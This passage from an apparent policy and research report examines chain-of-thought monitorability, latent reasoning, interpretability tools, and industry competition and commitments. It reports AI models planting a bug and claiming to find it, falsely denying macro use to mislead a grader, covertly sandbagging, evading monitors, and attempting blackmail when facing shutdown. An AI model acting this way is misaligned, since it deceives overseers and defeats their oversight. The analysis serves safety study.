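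Customers can easily see what a model costs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens. In a test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra and used 22% fewer output tokens. Its price per output token is also 20% lower, at $40 per million. If a customer's own work needed 22% fewer output tokens too, the output would cost about 38% less (1 − 0.78 × 0.80). A competitor that kept its models' reasoning longer so that it could be monitored would have to charge more, accept a lower profit or find the savings elsewhere.

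Customers still benefit from good monitoring, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can damage their systems or data. They can consult the monitorability results that OpenAI publishes in its system cards, but they can't compare developers this way unless others publish similar results, which is one reason OpenAI gave for releasing most of its evaluations. Until then, a business has to judge an agent mainly by its developer's record of incidents, and can't tell how much readable reasoning contributed to that record.

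## Could other tools monitor a model that reasons in latent space?

If developers could reliably read a model's activations, they would lose much less by giving up written reasoning. In the earlier example of 1,000 latent steps, a tool that could translate every vector the model feeds back would cut the opaque serial depth from about 100,000 layers to about 100. No existing tool comes close. The best ones have found suspicions and plans that ordinary models didn't write down, but they often get details wrong. Researchers have barely tested them on models that reason mainly in vectors.

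Even an accurate translation of a model's activations could leave out necessary steps without hurting the model's performance, because the model never reads the translation. A CoT has an advantage here because the model has to read its written steps to build on them, so it performs worse if it leaves out a necessary one.

The main tools differ in how much they tell a monitor and how much they cost:

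| Tool | What the monitor gets | Work needed to read one activation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for one property | One small multiplication |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of single words | One matrix multiplication, then the model's usual output step |
| Natural language autoencoder | A few short paragraphs | Generating about 500 tokens |

### Detectors for one property

A linear probe is a small detector that researchers train to recognize one property, such as whether a model is lying. They collect activations from cases with and without the property, then fit a formula that separates them:

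score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the direction that best separates the two groups, and b sets the threshold. A score above zero raises an alarm. The calculation takes so little compute that a developer can run it on every token. OpenAI's expanded monitoring system already includes a check of activations.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, points out that each probe measures only the concept its trainers chose. A probe can also respond to information the model stores but doesn't use. For example, a probe trained to detect lying might go off because the model is summarizing a novel about a liar. Training a probe also takes labelled examples, which are hard to find for plans that models keep out of their text.

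### Reading activations as single words

The same paper introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which doesn't require anyone to choose a property in advance. It finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation would affect the final layer at that position and later ones. They then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

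J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by this matrix and apply the step that normally turns the model's last activations into word probabilities. The averaging picks out what the model could output in many situations, not just its next output in one.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens produced the word "spider" from the middle layers of a Claude model, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" part of the activation for the "ant" part, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Similar swaps changed the answer as expected in 70% of two-step questions for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens therefore often finds concepts that the model is using, whereas a probe may detect concepts that the model doesn't use.

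The researchers use the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that these words describe. It holds at most about 25 strongly active words at a time and accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations. They compare it to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a shared store that lets many separate brain processes use the same information. *J-Space*, an explainer from outside Anthropic, reproduces a small example of the method on an open model.

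The J-lens has also revealed unspoken reactions. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 learned from emails that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. As it read them, the readout included "leverage" and "scandal", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the parts of the activations linked to words like "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. The model's perfect record had therefore depended partly on recognizing the test, though it still refused on ethical grounds in most runs.

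In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a real bug in some code, so it decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" and then "fake" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

A list of words is still much less informative than a sentence. The words "user" and "lie" could mean that the model thinks the user is lying or that it plans to lie to the user. Concepts without a one-word name may appear only in pieces or not at all. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some from later layers make no sense to the researchers.

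Some processing also bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Anthropic reports that without its J-space, Claude could still converse normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. The J-lens might therefore miss habitual misbehavior, as the researchers acknowledge.

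A model may have more trouble hiding a thought from the J-lens than from its CoT, though. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about various concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. It copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden concept was still among the J-lens's top five words in nearly every trial. Telling the model to ignore a concept suppressed it better than telling the model not to think about it. Astra can keep its CoT off a subject much of the time, but nobody has published the same J-lens test on Astra. Larger Claude models tended to be better at holding a concept in mind when told to, so control over activations may grow as control over text has.

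### Turning an activation into a paragraph

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, obtained connected text instead of single words. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer takes an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only that description and tries to reproduce the original activation. Training reduces the difference between the two:

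error = average of ‖h − reconstruct(describe(h))‖²

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by another Claude model. They also checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information was in their ordinary meaning.

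The researchers scored the reconstructions on a scale where always guessing the average activation gets 0 and a perfect copy gets 1. Training raised the score from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8. Anthropic says the descriptions also became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

Anthropic used NLAs to look for unspoken test awareness before it released Opus 4.6. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a grader read the NLA's description of the activation at each one. If any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model thought it was in a test, the response counted as aware. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its text.

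The 5% threshold came from real use of Claude for programming, where the method flagged 2 of 50 conversations, both about designing evaluations. With so few conversations, the true background rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 13%, so a result just above 5% doesn't mean much on its own. The method also magnifies rare mistakes because it flags a response if the grader flags any one of its 50 descriptions. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

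Stronger evidence came from changing how likely the model was to suspect a test. When the researchers pushed its activations towards test awareness, the measure rose in all six evaluations, and it fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences could be due to chance. The method seems to detect real differences in test awareness, but a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

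NLAs have also suggested motives that a model didn't state. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro even though its instructions prohibited macros, then added a line to its code claiming it hadn't used one. Its written output didn't mention anyone checking the work, but the NLA described the line as a trick to mislead a grader.

Such descriptions take a lot of computing power. Explaining every token of a 2,000-token CoT would require generating about a million tokens, and explaining a sample of 50 would require 25,000. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply NLAs to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, or to a whole production RL run. Training an NLA is also computationally demanding. For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, the RL stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. A developer could reduce the computation by using probes,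 which need much less of it, to decide which activations to describe in full, but it would miss anything the probes overlooked.

### Can these tools decode latent reasoning?

Nearly all this evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning. Latent-reasoning designs may be easier to read in one respect, because some can turn an unfinished thought into a word without any extra tool, as Coconut did on logic puzzles. But those puzzles had a short list of named next steps, which someone monitoring an open-ended research task wouldn't have.

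Looped models can offer a similar view. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops, so its final layers learned to produce a word after almost any number of them. A developer can therefore apply those layers after every loop and record the results for a monitor. Researchers who tried this on Huginn in short projects reported that they could read the intermediate states as words, which led some to think looped models might be easier to interpret than ordinary models of the same depth.

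In an informal test of the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model, the predicted token was the same after every loop more than 95% of the time. A monitor could focus on the remaining tokens, where the extra loops changed the output. But many of these changes affected only the phrasing, and the readout didn't explain any of them. In the cafeteria problem, a CoT would show the numbers and the subtraction, while the readout might show only that the model corrected "4" to "3". This limitation may be why an earlier study found little evidence of step-by-step calculation in Huginn, even though its states can produce words.

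It is unclear whether this would work for a model that always runs two loops, as Loopie does. Such a model never has to produce a word after the first loop, so the unfinished state may not make sense as a word. A J-lens or NLA might still help, but both describe an activation at one point and don't explain how the model computed it. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Anwen Hao proposes adapting the NLA so that its verbalizer describes the work done between an earlier layer and a later one. This is still an early idea, and Hao says only that it could explain such computation if it succeeds.

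A model that reasoned at length in vectors could also be harder to translate because it would have less need for words. The J-lens finds thoughts that a model is ready to say. Keeping thoughts in this form is useful for ordinary models because they have to write down the results of long reasoning, which a model that could pass vectors to itself for thousands of steps would not have to do. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen warned that such models might learn concepts that people don't understand, in which case a tool could not translate them by looking up the right English word.

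### When a fluent explanation is wrong

NLAs often invent details. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, their claims about the general topic of a text were accurate about 64% of the time, but quotations and numbers were correct only 24% of the time. Researchers could measure this because they had the text. They have no record of what a model was thinking, so they can't calculate an error rate for claims about its thinking, which matter most for monitoring.

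The problem is hard to avoid because the verbalizer is a capable language model and may infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, since repeated claims about a text were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to check individual claims reliably.

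Even a description with a good reconstruction score could miss something important. A score of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained, and the J-space, which seems to carry much of a model's deliberate reasoning, accounts for at most a tenth of the variation.

NLAs can also miss things. In the blackmail test, their descriptions showed less test awareness than Opus 4.6 had openly expressed, partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long response. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test. Results also depend on the layer. In a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit flaws in its reward system, descriptions from an NLA applied to a layer near the middle of the model referred to this aim, but those from a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

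Researchers can sometimes confirm an explanation by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, its NLA suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found English prompts paired with foreign-language answers. In another case, they edited an explanation to say that a system would penalize even numbers instead of rewarding them. When they converted the edit into a change in the model's activations, the model became more likely to give the odd number the user had asked for. This supports the original explanation, though the original behaviour was sensitive to small details and didn't seem to recur through Claude's public interface.

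A test with a known answer gives a better idea of how far an investigator can rely on these tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to work out why the model with the secret aim behaved as it did. The Decoder reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in only 12% of runs, while agents with other tools almost never did.

Training could make the tools less reliable. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" then became more prominent in its J-space even without an interruption, and its average dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the new concepts raised the score to 0.22, so they influenced its behaviour. But the experiment shows that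 training a model's text can change what the J-lens finds. Pressure that made the CoT misleading might affect the J-lens too, in which case a developer couldn't treat the two as independent checks.

### The dispute over replacing readable text

The reports about Astra in September 2026 started an argument over how much readable reasoning should matter. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that chain-of-thought interpretability had always been "so fragile as to be an unacceptable backstop for long-term AI safety". He thought the effort to protect it had been worthwhile, but opposed making human-readable reasoning a principle because he expected any strategy that depended on it to fail eventually.

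An OpenAI employee known as roon agreed, and argued that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models, whatever the method. He predicted that within a year, monitors based on a model's internals would be better than CoT monitors in some respects and worse in none. He added that this was not the position of OpenAI's alignment team.

Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that developers shouldn't break a useful tool just because it will fail one day, especially when they have no long-term replacement. Achiam answered that coordinating the industry around something so brittle was unsound. Shavit disagreed, noting that a body of research, much of it from OpenAI, measures how far people can rely on the CoT. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called the CoT the best current tool for safety and interpretability. He wasn't very worried about a model with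 twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he feared a gradual increase to many more loops.

Ryan Greenblatt doubted that strong, working interpretability would arrive within a year. He thought internals-based monitors might overtake chain-of-thought monitors in that time, but only because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value. He also found it "spooky" to depend on AI models to decode other models' activations. An NLA has this weakness, since its verbalizer starts as a copy of the model being studied.

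Both sides expected the CoT to become less useful, but they disagreed about whether developers should protect it in the meantime. Shavit, Nanda and Greenblatt have the stronger case, because a developer can use probes, the J-lens and NLAs without giving up text. Abandoning text would remove a source of evidence without making any of these tools more accurate. Achiam's warning still applies to a developer that relies so heavily on CoT monitoring that it neglects the alternatives. OpenAI said in Astra's system card that it was investigating one alternative, activation monitoring.

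So far, later evidence fits Greenblatt's forecast better than roon's. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra gave developers further reason to doubt CoT monitors, but they don't show that internals-based monitors have improved. No public, direct comparison has yet shown an internals-based monitor matching a CoT monitor across a broad set of tests, though roon's prediction has until September 2027 to come true.

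Astra's covert sandbagging would be a good first test, because OpenAI already knows which wrong answers were deliberate. OpenAI could run a probe, a J-lens and an NLA on the same answers and compare the results with the CoT monitor's. To support a switch to latent reasoning, the tools would also have to pass such tests on a model that does most of its reasoning in vectors.

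## Does competition push developers away from readable reasoning, and what could stop it?

A developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable pays the monitorability tax alone, while other companies and the public share the benefit of fewer accidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom on AI safety in general. Applied to readable reasoning, the argument depends on four claims:

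- Latent reasoning makes models better or cheaper.
- Rivals will copy a developer that adopts it.
- Much of the harm falls on others, so no developer takes all of it into account.
- Outsiders can't tell which developers have switched.

### How strong is the case for a race?

Small amounts of latent reasoning seem to help. In *SMELT*, running some layers twice saved up to 18% of training compute. Nobody has publicly shown a similar gain from large amounts. The largest looped models in published research use only a few loops, as *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes. If frontier models follow this pattern, competition will push developers towards somewhat deeper models that still need a CoT, but give them little reason to go further.

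But developers can also move away from readable reasoning without changing their architecture. OpenAI's November study found that models with better pretraining can do more without a CoT, and every developer is trying to improve its pretraining. This shift happens without anyone deciding to make it, and a ban on neuralese wouldn't stop it.

Rivals could copy a successful design quickly. Astra's reported loops resemble Huginn's published design, and converting an ordinary model into a looped one can take less than 1% of its original pretraining compute. But developers haven't generally adopted the technique yet. The 2025 position paper on monitoring the CoT cited the Huginn paper, so researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind knew about the technique at least a year before Astra. Apart from unconfirmed speculation about Claude Mythos, public reports of a looped frontier model concern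 only OpenAI.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in September that revealing how frontier models work helps others catch up, so developers should do it only when the public interest is extraordinary. But the published papers also helped outsiders understand what Astra might be doing, and they may discourage the most worrying designs by showing how little a model gains from dozens of loops.

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, could stay outside any agreement among the large American companies and adopt published designs. They may also gain more from loops, because many of their users have limited memory. So far, the open models that Redwood Research measured are far shallower than a latent-reasoning design would be. Open models are the easiest to check, because anyone can calculate their depth from the published design.

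Others would bear some of the harm from a switch away from readable reasoning, just as Hugging Face was harmed when OpenAI's agents broke into it. But the behaviour of OpenAI's models also harmed OpenAI, for example by leading to the 11-day pause in September. A developer uses its own models before anyone else does, so it is often the first to suffer if it can't supervise them.

The claim about secrecy has the most support. When the news about Astra broke, experts had little evidence beyond an anonymous source and Pachocki's short post. The policy writer Dean Ball compared this to arguing about public companies' finances on social media instead of reading audited accounts. Outsiders also can't easily test Astra's silent reasoning, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a setting to turn off Astra's written reasoning.

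### When does switching pay?

A simple example with invented numbers shows how these claims fit together. Two developers, A and B, both use readable reasoning, and each has a payoff of 0. If one of them switches to latent reasoning:

- It takes business worth 4 from the other.
- It loses c, because it can't supervise its own models as well.
- Both developers lose 2, because the new models make a serious accident more likely.

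Switching therefore changes a developer's own payoff by 4 − c − 2 = 2 − c, whatever its rival does.

| What the developers do | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |
| Only A switches | A: 1, B: −6 | A: −1, B: −6 |
| Both switch | A: −5, B: −5 | A: −7, B: −7 |

If c is 1, A does better by switching whatever B does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if B stays, and −5 instead of −6 if B switches. The same is true for B, so both switch and each ends up with −5. The 4 that each takes from the other cancels out, but both still have the extra risk and poorer oversight. If c is 3, each does better by staying, so both stay and get 0.

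Every switch leaves the two developers worse off by 4 + c in total, because one gains only the business that the other loses. Switching therefore hurts them as a pair at any value of c, but they avoid it only if c is greater than 2.

Real developers release several models a year, so they face this choice repeatedly. Suppose c is 1 and each developer promises to switch if the other does. A developer that switches secretly gains 1 in every round until its rival finds out, then loses 5 in every round after that. Both might therefore decide not to switch, even though switching is the better choice in any single round, but only if each expects to find out whether the other has switched.

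Making readable reasoning cheaper could also reduce what a developer gains from switching. In the example, if better methods cut the business at stake from 4 to 2.5, the developer would lose by switching even with c at 1 (2.5 − 1 − 2 = −0.5). The training method that Bakker and Anwar tested might be one such method. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged, though it made some of their CoTs longer.

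### Will the loss of oversight hold developers back?

Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks monitorability will soon become a major bottleneck for responsible developers. He argues that a given amount of misalignment does more damage in a more capable model, so a developer that can't monitor its models well will have to slow down. In the example's terms, he expects c to rise as models improve, and once c passes 2, a race would make no commercial sense.

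Some recent decisions support him, and suggest that poor control of a model can keep its developer from releasing it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release.

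However, OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra even though, as thezvi notes, it evaded CoT monitors better than its predecessor in some tests. The company still had monitors that could see the model's actions, which may have kept the penalty for weaker CoT monitoring low. So c was high enough to delay a model with serious control problems, but not to stop a further loss of monitorability.

The commercial reward may also grow with c. If a better model could take business worth 8 instead of 4, a developer would gain from switching until c reached 6. The developer might also underestimate c, because weaker monitoring finds fewer of the incidents that would show how large c is.

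Carroll's argument also applies only to developers that take the risk seriously. Suppose A's c is 3 and B's is 1. B switches and gets 1. A stays and gets −6, which is better than the −7 it would get by switching. A has acted responsibly, but it has lost business to B and is exposed to the extra risk B created. If A eventually can't afford to train frontier models, B will have the market to itself. Carroll's bottleneck can therefore explain why some developers hold back, but it doesn't protect them from a competitor that switches. Carroll also called for shared limits on how far monitorability may fall.

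### Could a false rumour start a race?

Pachocki said he disclosed Astra's approximate depth to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race. In the basic example, such reporting couldn't set off a race, because each developer's best choice is the same whatever its rival does. His concern makes sense if being left behind is worse than the example assumes.

Suppose c is 3, but a developer that stays after its rival has switched loses another 2 because investors and researchers leave. If B stays, A gets 0 by staying and −1 by switching, so it still prefers to stay. If B has switched, A gets −8 by staying and −7 by switching, so it prefers to switch. A will therefore switch if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to have switched already. If A is wrong, B may then switch in response, and both end up at −7.

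A rumour could also lower c. C includes the criticism a company would face from researchers, customers and its own staff for switching, and the reaction to the Astra report showed how strong this can be. If everyone came to believe that OpenAI had already abandoned readable reasoning, the next company would attract less criticism for doing so. If criticism accounted for 2 of the 3 points in c, removing it would be enough to make switching worthwhile.

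Pachocki's post gave rivals useful evidence that OpenAI had not gone far toward latent reasoning. But a company that had switched would also have reason to deny it. The post was credible mainly because people trusted him or expected that a false statement would be exposed, and neither is a reliable basis for restraint among competitors.

### When might developers switch?

*AI 2027* predicted a switch to neuralese in March 2027. After the first report about Astra, Thomas Larsen said events were moving faster than in the scenario. But a model that loops its layers a few times and still writes out its reasoning has not made that switch.

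Later forecasts are vaguer about dates. A participant in the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* put the chance that architectures with unbounded serial depth become a problem at about 25%, but thought developers would definitely have to deal with chains of thought that became hard to understand for other reasons, such as reinforcement learning.

The essay on Astra predicts that if anyone builds a model with a hidden depth of 10,000 operations, it will much more likely be looped than ordinary. Reaching that depth would take about 25 passes, by the count Fabien Roger used for GPT-3. The essay says it is uncertain whether so many loops would be practical.

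Alex Mallen was more pessimistic in September. He thought continuing in this direction would probably produce models that could reason privately for an unlimited time, and that their concepts might become unintelligible to people within years or even months. Groups of agents might then communicate in neuralese because it was more efficient, and a developer would lose a great deal by returning to natural language. If he is right about that loss, developers have more reason to agree on a limit before switching than to plan on switching back later.

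Ward and colleagues forecast 25 minutes of silent reasoning by 2030, even if no one adopts neuralese. They extrapolated from measurements, while the forecasts about architecture are personal judgements about what a few companies will decide in private.

### What have developers promised?

OpenAI has made the most specific public promise about monitorability. In Astra's system card, OpenAI said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new evidence about alignment. It left several things undefined:

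- **The measure.** Astra often evaded monitors that read only its CoT but rarely evaded those that also saw its actions, so the result depends on which monitor the limit applies to.
- **The starting point.** A limit measured from Astra would allow a greater total loss than one measured from Sol.
- **The exception.** OpenAI didn't say what evidence would allow it to go further.
- **The consequence.** Reaching the limit could mean stopping a training run, delaying a release or adding more monitors.

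Employees and critics know from the promise that a limit exists, so they can press the company about it. But the promise does little to reassure a competitor deciding whether to hold back.

Anthropic has made broader promises about the pace of development. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. None of these headings mentions readable reasoning, though an auditor could examine it under several of them.

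Amodei also described how one company's good practices can spread. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often then take more interest in that practice. This "Race to the Top" would raise c for a developer that gave up readable reasoning by making hiring harder. But thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also competing to build more powerful AI, which encourages rivals to speed up.

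Anthropic acknowledges the commercial pressure in its October share prospectus, which warns investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The company says it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Outsiders can't confirm the original schedule or the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the news spread, but index funds were buying the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution.

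Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave developers a way to compare models' depth, but outsiders can't determine the depth of the company's Gemini models from their figures for the open Gemma models. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has supported a standards body for frontier AI and a global agreement to keep humans in control of it, but neither proposal specifically limits latent reasoning.

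Meta and xAI have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the accord's four voluntary commitments are internal controls, a team to oversee them, independent assessments and a board committee that receives the results. None specifically concerns readable reasoning. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese laboratories do not appear to have made any separate public pledge on the subject.

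The closest thing to a common industry position is the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published in January, before Astra. It recommends that developers prefer architectures that need a CoT for serial reasoning until interpretability tools can provide similar insight, and that they treat the harm to monitoring as "a significant con" of latent reasoning. But the recommendation applies only "all else equal", and all else isn't equal for a developer considering a switch, who expects a better or cheaper model. The brief doesn't specify how large a gain would justify a given loss of monitorability.

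### Publishing depth and no-CoT scores

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested that developers regularly publish the range of opaque serial depths across their most capable models, including unreleased research prototypes. The proposal covers any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. It includes prototypes because a company can abandon a bad design more easily before investing heavily in it.

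An outside evaluator would verify the figures without necessarily seeing the architecture. Interviews with employees and a way for them to report false statements to the evaluator might be enough. This arrangement would reveal few secrets, especially if developers gave each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth. Employees would also have to feel safe speaking, and OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers shows why they would need explicit permission to talk to the evaluator.

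Redwood also suggests comparing a model's general ability with its ability when it can't write out any reasoning (no-CoT), each of which could be measured with an index that combines many benchmarks. Suppose that in past models, each 10-point rise in the general index came with an 8-point rise in the no-CoT index. A new architecture that raised the general index by 10 points and the no-CoT index by 16 would be increasing silent reasoning ability unusually fast. A rise in no-CoT ability alone wouldn't show this, since better models usually gain some of that ability anyway.

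Developers would also share evidence about how well monitors work and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would run their own tests, including attempts to train a model to hide its reasoning, and report publicly about every six months. Each company would publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show they are safe, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood also wants companies to reveal roughly what share of their research compute and staff goes to such architectures, which could give others early warning of a switch.

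These disclosures would address most of what people argued about after the Astra report. They would correct false rumours and let competitors respond to a real switch, but they wouldn't directly make switching less profitable. A verified figure for the deepest model in real use wouldn't show whether OpenAI could later run Astra with more loops, unless the company also disclosed the greatest depth at which the model performs well.

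Davies and Bearman propose four other indicators: how natural the CoT is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the CoT helps them do so. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor shows why the last one is useful. The CoT made detection worse, and a single score for the full system would have hidden that. Davies and Bearman audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none of them disclosed all four.

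draganover notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since voluntarily released perplexity scores for their pretrained models, and wants every frontier developer to publish how these scores relate to no-CoT ability, as OpenAI has done. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI asked other companies to publish their perplexity scores and proposed using perplexity as a measure for pacing development. Publishing these scores could help with the part of the problem that comes from better pretraining, which a depth figure would miss.

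Voluntary disclosure can put the more open company at a disadvantage. OpenAI published detailed evidence that Astra was harder to monitor and faced heavy criticism for it. A company that published nothing would have given critics less evidence to use. Developers would have more reason to report bad results if their competitors had to answer the same questions.

### Should developers agree on a shared limit?

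Several researchers have called for a commitment that covers multiple developers, including Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who did so before OpenAI fired them. The participants in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* disagree about whether the commitment should restrict a model's architecture or what the model can do without being detected.

Under the opening proposal, a company would use a model internally only if the model couldn't complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor noticing, even after testers tried hard to bring out its abilities. The monitor could read the CoT, use interpretability tools or do both, so a developer could adopt latent reasoning if it found another way to supervise the model. If the model failed the test, the developer could improve the monitor or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor.

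The main objection is that the test comes too late. By then, many people have worked on the model and the company wants to use it, which gives them a strong incentive to find that it passed. They would argue over whether the testers had tried hard enough and whether the results applied to real use. Undoing a change of architecture could mean repeating an extremely expensive training run, so the company would be tempted to try a little extra training instead.

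The effects of a new architecture might also be hard to see at first. Suppose silent reasoning normally doubles every 12 months, and a new design shortens this to eight. After four months, the new model would be only about 12% ahead of the old trend, which could easily be measurement error. After two years, it would be at double the old trend, but the company might have built its next several models around the design. The critic who makes this argument therefore wants an architectural limit now, before companies invest heavily. The person who made the proposal replied that it is easier to stop a design once there is clear evidence of harm.

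One advantage of an architectural rule is that people can apply it before training. One participant thinks a ban on unbounded serial depth is feasible because the term has a precise mathematical definition. Another doubts that terms such as "neuralese" are clear enough for binding rules. Redwood's depth measure partly addresses this concern, but developers would still have to choose a maximum depth, and nobody knows at what depth the danger begins.

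A limit on architecture alone would be too narrow. If OpenAI is right that Astra's architecture explains little of its lower monitorability, such a limit would have left most of the problem in place. The sabotage test might also have missed part of it, because OpenAI's best monitors caught almost all of Astra's sabotage but couldn't reliably detect its deliberate underperformance. The best approach would probably combine a depth limit with tests for several kinds of misconduct. Critics in the discussion also suggest publishing verified monitorability results without setting a pass mark, which would give companies less reason to manipulate the tests.

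A shared limit could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities if the agreement collapsed. If latent reasoning had turned out to be much more efficient by then, developers could apply years of accumulated compute to the newly permitted designs at once, and capabilities might rise more abruptly than if the change had been gradual. This risk is a reason to improve interpretability and study deeper models under strict controls while the limit holds. It is a weaker reason to give up the limit, because the efficiency gains that researchers have measured so far are modest.

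### Can outside auditors verify compliance?

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, compared with the three days it had to test Astra before release. Apollo will assess four claims, including that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will analyze models' internals, which could show whether other tools can make up for a less informative chain of thought.

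Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms are much better than secrecy, but they could still leave readers unable to judge a claim about architecture. thezvi considers the access narrower than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

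Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose their evaluators and agreed to the arrangements voluntarily, so they can also decide whether to renew them.

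A developer can limit even a government evaluator. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily restricted how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) processed raw reasoning. The restriction may have protected that reasoning from competitors, but it also meant that AISI had to check one OpenAI product with another. An audit agreement could avoid this by letting the auditor run a different company's model, or an open one, on secure computers.

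Time is another constraint. AISI couldn't finish testing Astra's monitorability in agentic tasks before the release. An auditor who arrives at the end of development can measure the finished model but has little chance to influence its architecture. To verify a limit on latent reasoning, the auditor would need to review large training runs before they begin.

In September, CNN reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, writes that the talks grew out of an essay by Hassabis, who used the US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as his model. The body could apply the same tests to every member, which would make results easier to compare. It couldn't examine companies that didn't join unless the law required them to cooperate.

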